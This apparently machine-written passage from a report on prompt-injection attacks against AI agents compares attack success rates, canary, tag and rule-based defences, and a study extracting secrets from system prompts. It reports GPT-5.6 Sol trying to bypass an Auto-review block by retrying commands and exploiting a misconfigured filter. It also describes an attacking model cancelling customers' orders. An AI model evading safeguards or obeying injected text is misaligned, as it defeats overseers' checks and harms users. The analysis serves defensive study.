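If the three cards used the same test, GPT-Red succeeded 20 times as often against Luna, the free model, as against Astra. Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship. A company's best figure may therefore describe a model that most of its users don't have. These results predate GPT-6.2, which has a separate card, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17.

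The 97.13% is therefore a rate per query, not the share of scenarios that withstood attack. If attempts were independent and each had a 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have a 35% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and a 95% chance in 100.

The figure also doesn't measure a user's risk of a breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) points out about the GPT-5.6 results. That risk also depends on how often attackers target the user and what the agent can do. For GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic reports a success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks and about 0.05% for direct ones. How well a chatbot resists attacks from its own users is evidently a poor guide to how well an agent resists attacks in strangers' emails.

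### A trained attacker and older static tests

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by having it attack defending models that improved at the same time. According to The Decoder, it found a working attack in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. It also manipulated an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, changing prices and cancelling other customers' orders.

People did much better than the automated search in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran. The two comparisons used different people and programs, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that specially trained attackers have improved quickly.

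OpenAI's older tests, which use known attacks, were less informative about GPT-5.6 Sol. The model scored 1.000 out of 1 on a test that places attacks in the output of connected services. On a harder test with search results and function calls, it scored 0.910, up from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 Thinking. OpenAI dropped both tests from the Astra card because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. Despite the model's perfect score on the first test, GPT-Red still succeeded in 3.77% of its queries.

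The drawback of GPT-Red is that OpenAI also uses it for training. According to OpenAI's page on GPT-Red, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist injections by using GPT-Red as the attacker, and it continued this approach with Astra. A model trained this way may resist the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to use without becoming equally resistant to other attackers. In its jailbreak tests for Astra, OpenAI addresses the same problem by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it did not use in training.

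A Gray Swan benchmark provides a partial outside check. It tested Astra on 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held earlier in 2026. The attacks covered coding, tool use and operating a computer, and their goals included stealing data and making unauthorised payments. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On this benchmark, the attacker's success rate fell to about a third of its earlier level, whereas GPT-Red's fell to about an eighteenth. The benchmarks count successes differently, but this explains only a little of the gap. If the attempts were independent, 27.0% and 8.5% over 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, which is still only a 3.5-fold improvement. The most likely explanation is that Astra's training helped most against the attacker used in that training. The benchmarks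 also contain different tasks, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Safeguards inside the total

Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with OpenAI's safeguards on, and the card gives no result for the same version with them off. The 8.5% therefore reflects the combined performance of the model and its safeguards. The card doesn't specify whether the tested version of GPT-5.6 Sol had safeguards too. If it didn't, both safeguards and training may have contributed to the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5%, and there is no way to separate their effects.

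The attacks were also a fixed collection. Their writers may have revised them against other models, but nobody adapted them to Astra. In this report's terms, they were static attacks with repeated attempts, which are easier to defend against than Shade's 200 adaptive attempts against Opus 4.6. The card's section on injection also doesn't give a false positive rate or a delay.

OpenAI does describe some of its products' safeguards. One, called Safe Url, is the check described earlier for conversation data about to go to a third party. According to Blockchain News, it covers several products, including the Atlas browser and the Deep Research tool.

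Auto-review in Codex is an output filter that uses a second model. When the coding agent tries to run certain commands outside its restricted environment, the second model checks whether they are safe. If a command fails the check, Auto-review blocks it and instructs the agent not to attempt anything similar.

Such a filter has to stop the agent from bypassing it, even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI tested this by starting each run just after a rejection. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured Auto-review. Astra made no such attempts. OpenAI built the test after training Astra, so Astra could not have been trained on it. Bao reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna did not exploit the gaps either.

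Training a model to be suspicious of injections can also make it mistake other things for them. Bao reports from the same card that the newer models sometimes mistook obstacles in OpenAI's tests for prompt injections. A deployed agent that makes this mistake might distrust a genuine warning from its operator. The mistake resembles a filter's false alarm, but it happens inside the agent's model, which has no threshold to adjust.

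### Google's tests of defences for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar view of external defences some months before the 2025 test of twelve defences. Its report *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes automated attacks that try to make Gemini send a user's private information to an outsider through a tool call. The attacks revise their text based on how the model behaves, and Google runs them repeatedly on successive versions of Gemini.

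Google DeepMind tested several defences that leave the model unchanged, including Spotlighting. These defences greatly reduced the success of attacks that weren't designed to evade them, but were much less effective against attacks that could adapt. Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks, which made the model more resistant. Google recommends combining this training with external checks, because neither is reliable alone.

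This agrees with what Nasr and colleagues later found, but the two results are not fully independent because some of the same researchers worked on both studies. The Google report is still notable because the company tested defences for its own product and published the failures.

Google's more recent figures don't isolate the effect of its filters. Kurakin and colleagues tested Gemini 3.6 Flash with its built-in defences and Gemini 4 Argon with the external defences off, using different scenarios for each. Neither model has a result on the same scenarios with the opposite setting. Google also sells Model Armor as a separate filter, and the independent figures for it come from the 2025 test.

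The table shows how much the companies' conditions differ:

| Model | Attacks | What the ASR counts | Safeguards off | Safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Adaptive | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Fixed | At least one success in 15 attempts | – | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Adaptive | Scenarios broken within 25 queries | – | 7.5% |
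| Gemini 4 Argon | Adaptive | Scenarios broken within 320 queries | 34% | – |

These figures don't establish that GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards is safer than Gemini 4 Argon would be with Google's, because each company, or a contractor working with it, decided which tasks to include, how strong the attacker should be and when to stop. Such choices can greatly affect the result. In Anthropic's tests, the same model scored 0% or 78.6% depending on the type of agent. A company's figures are more useful for comparing two versions of its own product under the same test, or the same version with and without a filter.

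Outside companies have started to run their own tests. One is *FrontierBreach*, from PromptArmor, a security company that shares its name with the detector described earlier. It tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the attacker's goals include data theft and ransomware. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which anyone has successfully attacked Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's newest models. The company sells security services, so it has an interest in finding such attacks. But a single success that others can check shows that the model is not immune, even if the success rate depends on PromptArmor's choice of tasks.

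## Whether a secret survives an attacker who can keep trying

Known-answer detection and MELON both failed in tests where the attacker did not have their secrets. These failures suggest a general argument against secret-knowledge defences:

1. The attacker can try many texts and observe which ones work.
2. The model processes the secret in the same prompt as the attacker's text.
3. A search for a working text needs only this feedback, not the secret itself.

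Therefore, an attacker who can keep trying will probably get past the check, however hard the secret is to guess.

The conclusion also depends on successful attack texts existing and being common enough for a search to find. This has usually been true of the defences researchers have attacked so far, but the conclusion would not apply to a defence that made such texts extremely rare.

### Three meanings of "leak"

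People use "leak" for three different failures, and a new key fully repairs none of them:

| What happens | Does the attacker learn the secret? | Does a new key help? |
|---|---|---|
| The model discloses the value, for example by printing a password | Yes | Yes, until the next disclosure |
| The attacker's text makes the model use the secret correctly | No | No |
| The attacker infers that a check exists and what passes it | Not necessarily | Only if the change also alters what passes |

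An office door with a guard has similar weaknesses. A thief can copy the guard's badge, persuade the guard to open the door, or notice that nobody checks deliveries. Changing the badge stops only a thief who copied the old one.

The output filter tested by Deep and colleagues let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, but it protects only against disclosure. Known-answer detection can fail without the attacker learning the key, because an attack succeeds if the detector still repeats the key correctly. In MELON's results, the attacker's search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without knowledge of what passes the check and in 95% with it. An attacker can get the same kind of information by seeing which attempts are blocked.

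The difference matters when an operator decides where to keep an agent's passwords. If the program adds the bank password only when the agent calls the payment tool, the password is never in the prompt and the agent can't disclose it. But an injected email could still make the agent send a payment with it.

### Secrets in 363 system prompts

The broadest test of disclosure is a November 2026 study from the University of Campinas in Brazil, *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*. It covers the 363 models listed on October 6, 2026, by OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many companies' models. The researchers put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and instructed the model never to reveal it.

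The attacker was an AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and a human researcher steered it part of the time. It could only send messages as an ordinary user, so its attacks were direct injections. A program between the agent and the models replaced the code with a placeholder wherever it appeared in a reply, so the agent learned whether an attempt had succeeded but never saw the code.

The code was disclosed by 296 models and withheld by 50, and the researchers could not test the other 17. Guessing the code was infeasible because there were about 5 × 10²⁸ possibilities, but feedback about whether an attempt had succeeded was enough for an attacker to extract it.

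Most models were captured quickly. The first prepared message captured 116, and six more prepared approaches captured another 118. Techniques from the research literature added two. The agent then worked alone for about five and a half hours and captured 59 more. About 2,700 further conversations, with the researcher steering, captured only one more.

The 50 remaining models included many of the newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. But newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 disclosed the code, although the older GPT-5 had kept it secret. One of the 50, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.6-Pro, never printed the code, but the researchers think its behaviour might let an attacker extract it indirectly.

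The study used a meaningless code, and a model might guard a credit card number more carefully. The researchers counted only exact copies, so they would have missed a code that a model disclosed in altered form. They tested no defences beyond the order to keep the code secret. A model that kept the code secret under these attacks might still reveal it under another.

The paper advises developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce important rules outside the model. Developers who use known-answer detection can't keep the key out of the detector's prompt, because the detector has to repeat it.

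### Why an unguessable key may not help

A seven-letter key has about 8 billion possible values. Nasr and colleagues' search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and an attacker who guessed the key that many times would have about a one in ten million chance of finding it.

Choudhary and colleagues accept that nobody will guess the key, but they reject the assumption that the detector outputs the key only when it follows the operator's instruction. In their test, the detector output the right key for 94.8% of 500 fresh keys. Each of those outputs also contained a marker word that the attacker's text had asked for, so the detector must have been following that text.

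A cryptographic key gives much better protection because ordinary code handles it. In message authentication, for example, the sender's program uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the message. The receiver's program repeats the calculation and compares the results. Neither program follows instructions in the message, so an attacker can't word a message to make them produce a valid code. With a well-designed scheme, the attacker has to guess, and the size of the key determines how long that takes. A million guesses at a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, would almost certainly fail.

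As Nasr and colleagues explain, cryptographers define security against every possible attacker within stated limits on computing power. A language model with a key in its prompt has no comparable guarantee. Choudhary and colleagues compare known-answer detection to early definitions of secure encryption, which covered only the encrypted message and missed attacks that used other information. Known-answer detection likewise checks the detector's output but not how the detector produced it.

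### How attempts add up

With a 0.4% chance of success per attempt, the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 3.9% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 200 | 55% |
| 750 | 95% |

Real attempts are not independent, partly because some agents are much weaker than others. Suppose one agent in 50 obeys an injection 20% of the time and the other 49 never do. The average success rate per attempt is still 0.4%, but 200 attempts on each agent would break only the weak ones, which are 2% of the total. Independent attempts at the same average rate would break 55%.

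Published results often fall between these extremes. The June 2026 paper *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

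An attacker who sees the result of one attempt can improve the next. In a small experiment by Jain and colleagues, only attackers who remembered earlier replies won any battles. The attacker's skill also matters. Kurakin and colleagues found that their own attack did better than a publicly available one.

Many real attackers get few tries and little feedback. If an attack succeeds 0.4% of the time, someone who sends a single email to a stranger has a 0.4% chance of success. But an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can send the same email to 1,000 people. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 98%. If all 1,000 people used the same assistant with the same settings, the email might instead work on nearly all of them or on none.

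### Canary defences against six adaptive attacks

A canary is a value or signal that a defender plants so that a change in it reveals an attack. DataSentinel's key is a canary, and MELON's masked run serves a similar purpose. The June 2026 paper *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* tested DataSentinel, MELON and Spotlighting on AgentDojo.

The attackers knew everything about each defence except its secret credentials, and they revised their texts after seeing how the agent behaved. Four of the six attacks had a limit of 80 to 260 queries per case. The researchers set the agent's randomness to zero, so an attacker should have gained nothing by repeating a text without changing it.

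Each cell gives the average ASR for five static attacks, then for the six adaptive ones:

| Defence | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% / 32.1% | 13.5% / 14.2% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% / 28.3% | 11.0% / 12.5% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% / 27.9% | 11.9% / 16.7% |
| MELON | 3.9% / 20.8% | 4.5% / 14.6% |

The two figures in a cell are not directly comparable because the static attacks covered 420 cases, while the adaptive ones covered 40 that the researchers chose because the undefended agent was already vulnerable. It is fairer to compare each defence with the undefended agent under the same attacks. On Qwen3-4B, MELON reduced the static ASR by 88% but the adaptive ASR by only 35%. DataSentinel's reduction fell from 30% to 13%. Spotlighting reduced the ASR by only about 12% in both tests.

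On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive attacks succeeded slightly more often with either canary defence than without one. They had one more success in 240 against MELON and six more against DataSentinel. These differences are too small to show that the defences did harm, but on average the defences provided no measurable protection.

The paper's explanation is that a canary check reacts to a visible sign, such as a missing key or a matching tool call, and an attack can reach its goal without producing that sign. This fits the argument well, but both agents ran on small models, and the paper also promotes a rival defence, RETA. RETA keeps nothing secret and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request. Adaptive attacks against it succeeded 2.9% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 3.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, while utility without an attack fell by one to three percentage points.

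### Fresh keys and random delimiters

One reply to the argument is to draw a new key for every request. This stops an attacker from accumulating knowledge of the secret, but the search for a working attack doesn't require that knowledge. Known-answer detection already uses fresh keys, and an attack still defeated it in Choudhary and colleagues' test with 500 of them. Because the attack worked with nearly any key, someone could develop it on their own copy of the detector, with their own keys, and then use it against somebody else's.

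Fresh keys do help against disclosure. A code that a model prints stops working once the key changes, and an attacker who is extracting a secret piece by piece has to start again.

Random delimiters are meant to separate outside text from the instructions in the same prompt. The program encloses the outside text between strings that the attacker can't predict, so the attacker can't fake the end of the enclosed section. But the text is still in the prompt, and the model can follow an instruction inside the delimiters. The *Adaptive Evaluation* paper cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models don't reliably separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor further training fixes this.

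FATH, a more elaborate defence, also uses unpredictable strings. When tests used its fresh delimiters without the rest of the defence, adaptive attacks succeeded in 34% to 56% of cases, depending on the attacker's goal.

### Authentication tags

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *FATH*, add a check by ordinary code. For each query, the program does the following:

1. It uses a cryptographic function to generate five new tags. Two mark the user's instruction and the outside text in the prompt. The other three are for the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its answers to anyone else.
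2. It tells the model to put each part of its reply between the right tags, and includes worked examples.
3. It extracts the text between the tags for the user's answer and discards everything else.

The model may therefore respond to an injected instruction, as long as it labels that response correctly. Code outside the model makes the final selection, so the premise about a shared prompt only partly holds. But the tags are still in the prompt, and the model decides which answer goes between them.

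Wang and colleagues tested FATH with attacks that they had adapted to it by hand. They used three attacker goals, with 100 user requests for each:

| Agent model and defence | Return a planted link | Answer an unrelated question | Do a different classification task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no defence | 61% | 70% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5, FATH | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, no defence | 60% | 98% | 72% |
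| Llama 3 8B, FATH | 26% | 34% | 31% |

On Llama 3, the attacker did not know the secret tags, which changed with every query. The program returns only the text between the tags for the user's answer, so when it returned the attacker's answer, the model must have put it there.

The adaptive attacks on FATH succeeded in 6% to 18% of cases when the secret tags were removed, and in 34% to 56% when the rule for sorting answers was removed, leaving only the delimiters. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the sorting rather than from secrecy. The paper attributes these results to GPT-3.5, but the undefended rates in the same table match those for Llama 3 elsewhere in the paper, so at least one row is probably mislabelled.

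FATH did better on the InjecAgent benchmark, where no attack succeeded with either model. An automated attack with access to Llama 3's parameters succeeded in 70% of cases without a defence and in none with FATH, though its only goal was to make the model print a fixed word. FATH also made ordinary answers worse. GPT-3.5 judged the answers of both models, and gave Llama 3's an average of 6.7 out of 10 with FATH, down from 8.3 without it, and its own 6.9, down from 7.9. Both models are now old, and nobody seems to have published an independent test of FATH.

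### Less feedback and fewer attempts

An operator can also try to hide the results of attacks, so that the attacker can't see whether they worked. Jain and colleagues' results for attackers without memory suggest that this can help a great deal. But hiding only the secret is not enough, since the agent in the Campinas study extracted codes it never saw.

Hiding the outcome is harder when the attacker wants to receive something. If a hijacked agent forwards a file to an outside address, the attacker learns that the attack worked when the file arrives. An attacker can also buy the same assistant, plant texts in their own inbox and watch what it does. CAISI's strongest attack worked on tasks that CAISI had not used to develop it, which suggests that attacks practised this way can also work on new targets.

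Rate limits restrict how many times an attacker can try. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of one against prompt injection. The nearest evidence comes from figures for Claude Opus 4.5, where the attack success rate with 10 attempts was roughly half the rate with 100, and the rate with one attempt was about a thirteenth of it. A strict limit could therefore be worth having, but it would not have protected the 116 models that disclosed their code in response to the first prepared message.

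Limits on repeated attempts are easier to apply to a chatbot than to an agent. A chatbot's operator can count messages from each account, but someone who plants text in emails or web pages may have no account with the operator and can use many addresses and sites. If the attacker uses a private copy of the agent to search for an injection that works, a limit on the victim's agent doesn't restrict that search.

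### Checks outside the model

The most direct way to avoid putting the defence in the same prompt as the attacker's text is to enforce security in code outside the agent's model. The rules can be public because they don't depend on the attacker not knowing them.

*Adaptive Evaluation* tests one such system, Progent. Before each tool call, Progent's code compares the tool's name and arguments with a list of permitted actions. Progent is vulnerable because a language model writes this list and can extend it after reading tool outputs, which may contain the attacker's text. LaunchSafe, the security company behind the paper, targeted that model with an adaptive attack designed to make harmful calls seem legitimate.

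The agent and the rule-writing model both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. LaunchSafe used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, paired them with all the attacker goals and ran the whole test three times:

| Suite | No defence | Progent, static attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
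| Average ASR | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace results are not evidence for or against Progent, because the agent ignored the injections there even without a defence. In the other two suites, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from about 39% to 6% under the static attack and 4% under the adaptive one.

An adaptive attack that does worse than a static one is probably a weak attack. LaunchSafe suspects that making the text seem harmless to the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey it. Progent's designers had tried adaptive attacks with GPT-4o and reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2%. *AutoDojo*, by Ma and colleagues, provides some outside support. Five defences stopped nearly all static attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all of them except Progent.

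The protection reduced utility under the static attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. LaunchSafe builds security tools on the same principle, so it has a stake in the approach, but it reports these drawbacks and calls the result preliminary.

Public rules also leave some attacks possible. An injection could make the agent write a misleading summary, which needs no forbidden tool call, or it could reach its goal using only calls that the rules allow, such as a payment during a task that involves paying bills. LaunchSafe did not test attacks limited to permitted calls, and names them as the next thing to study.
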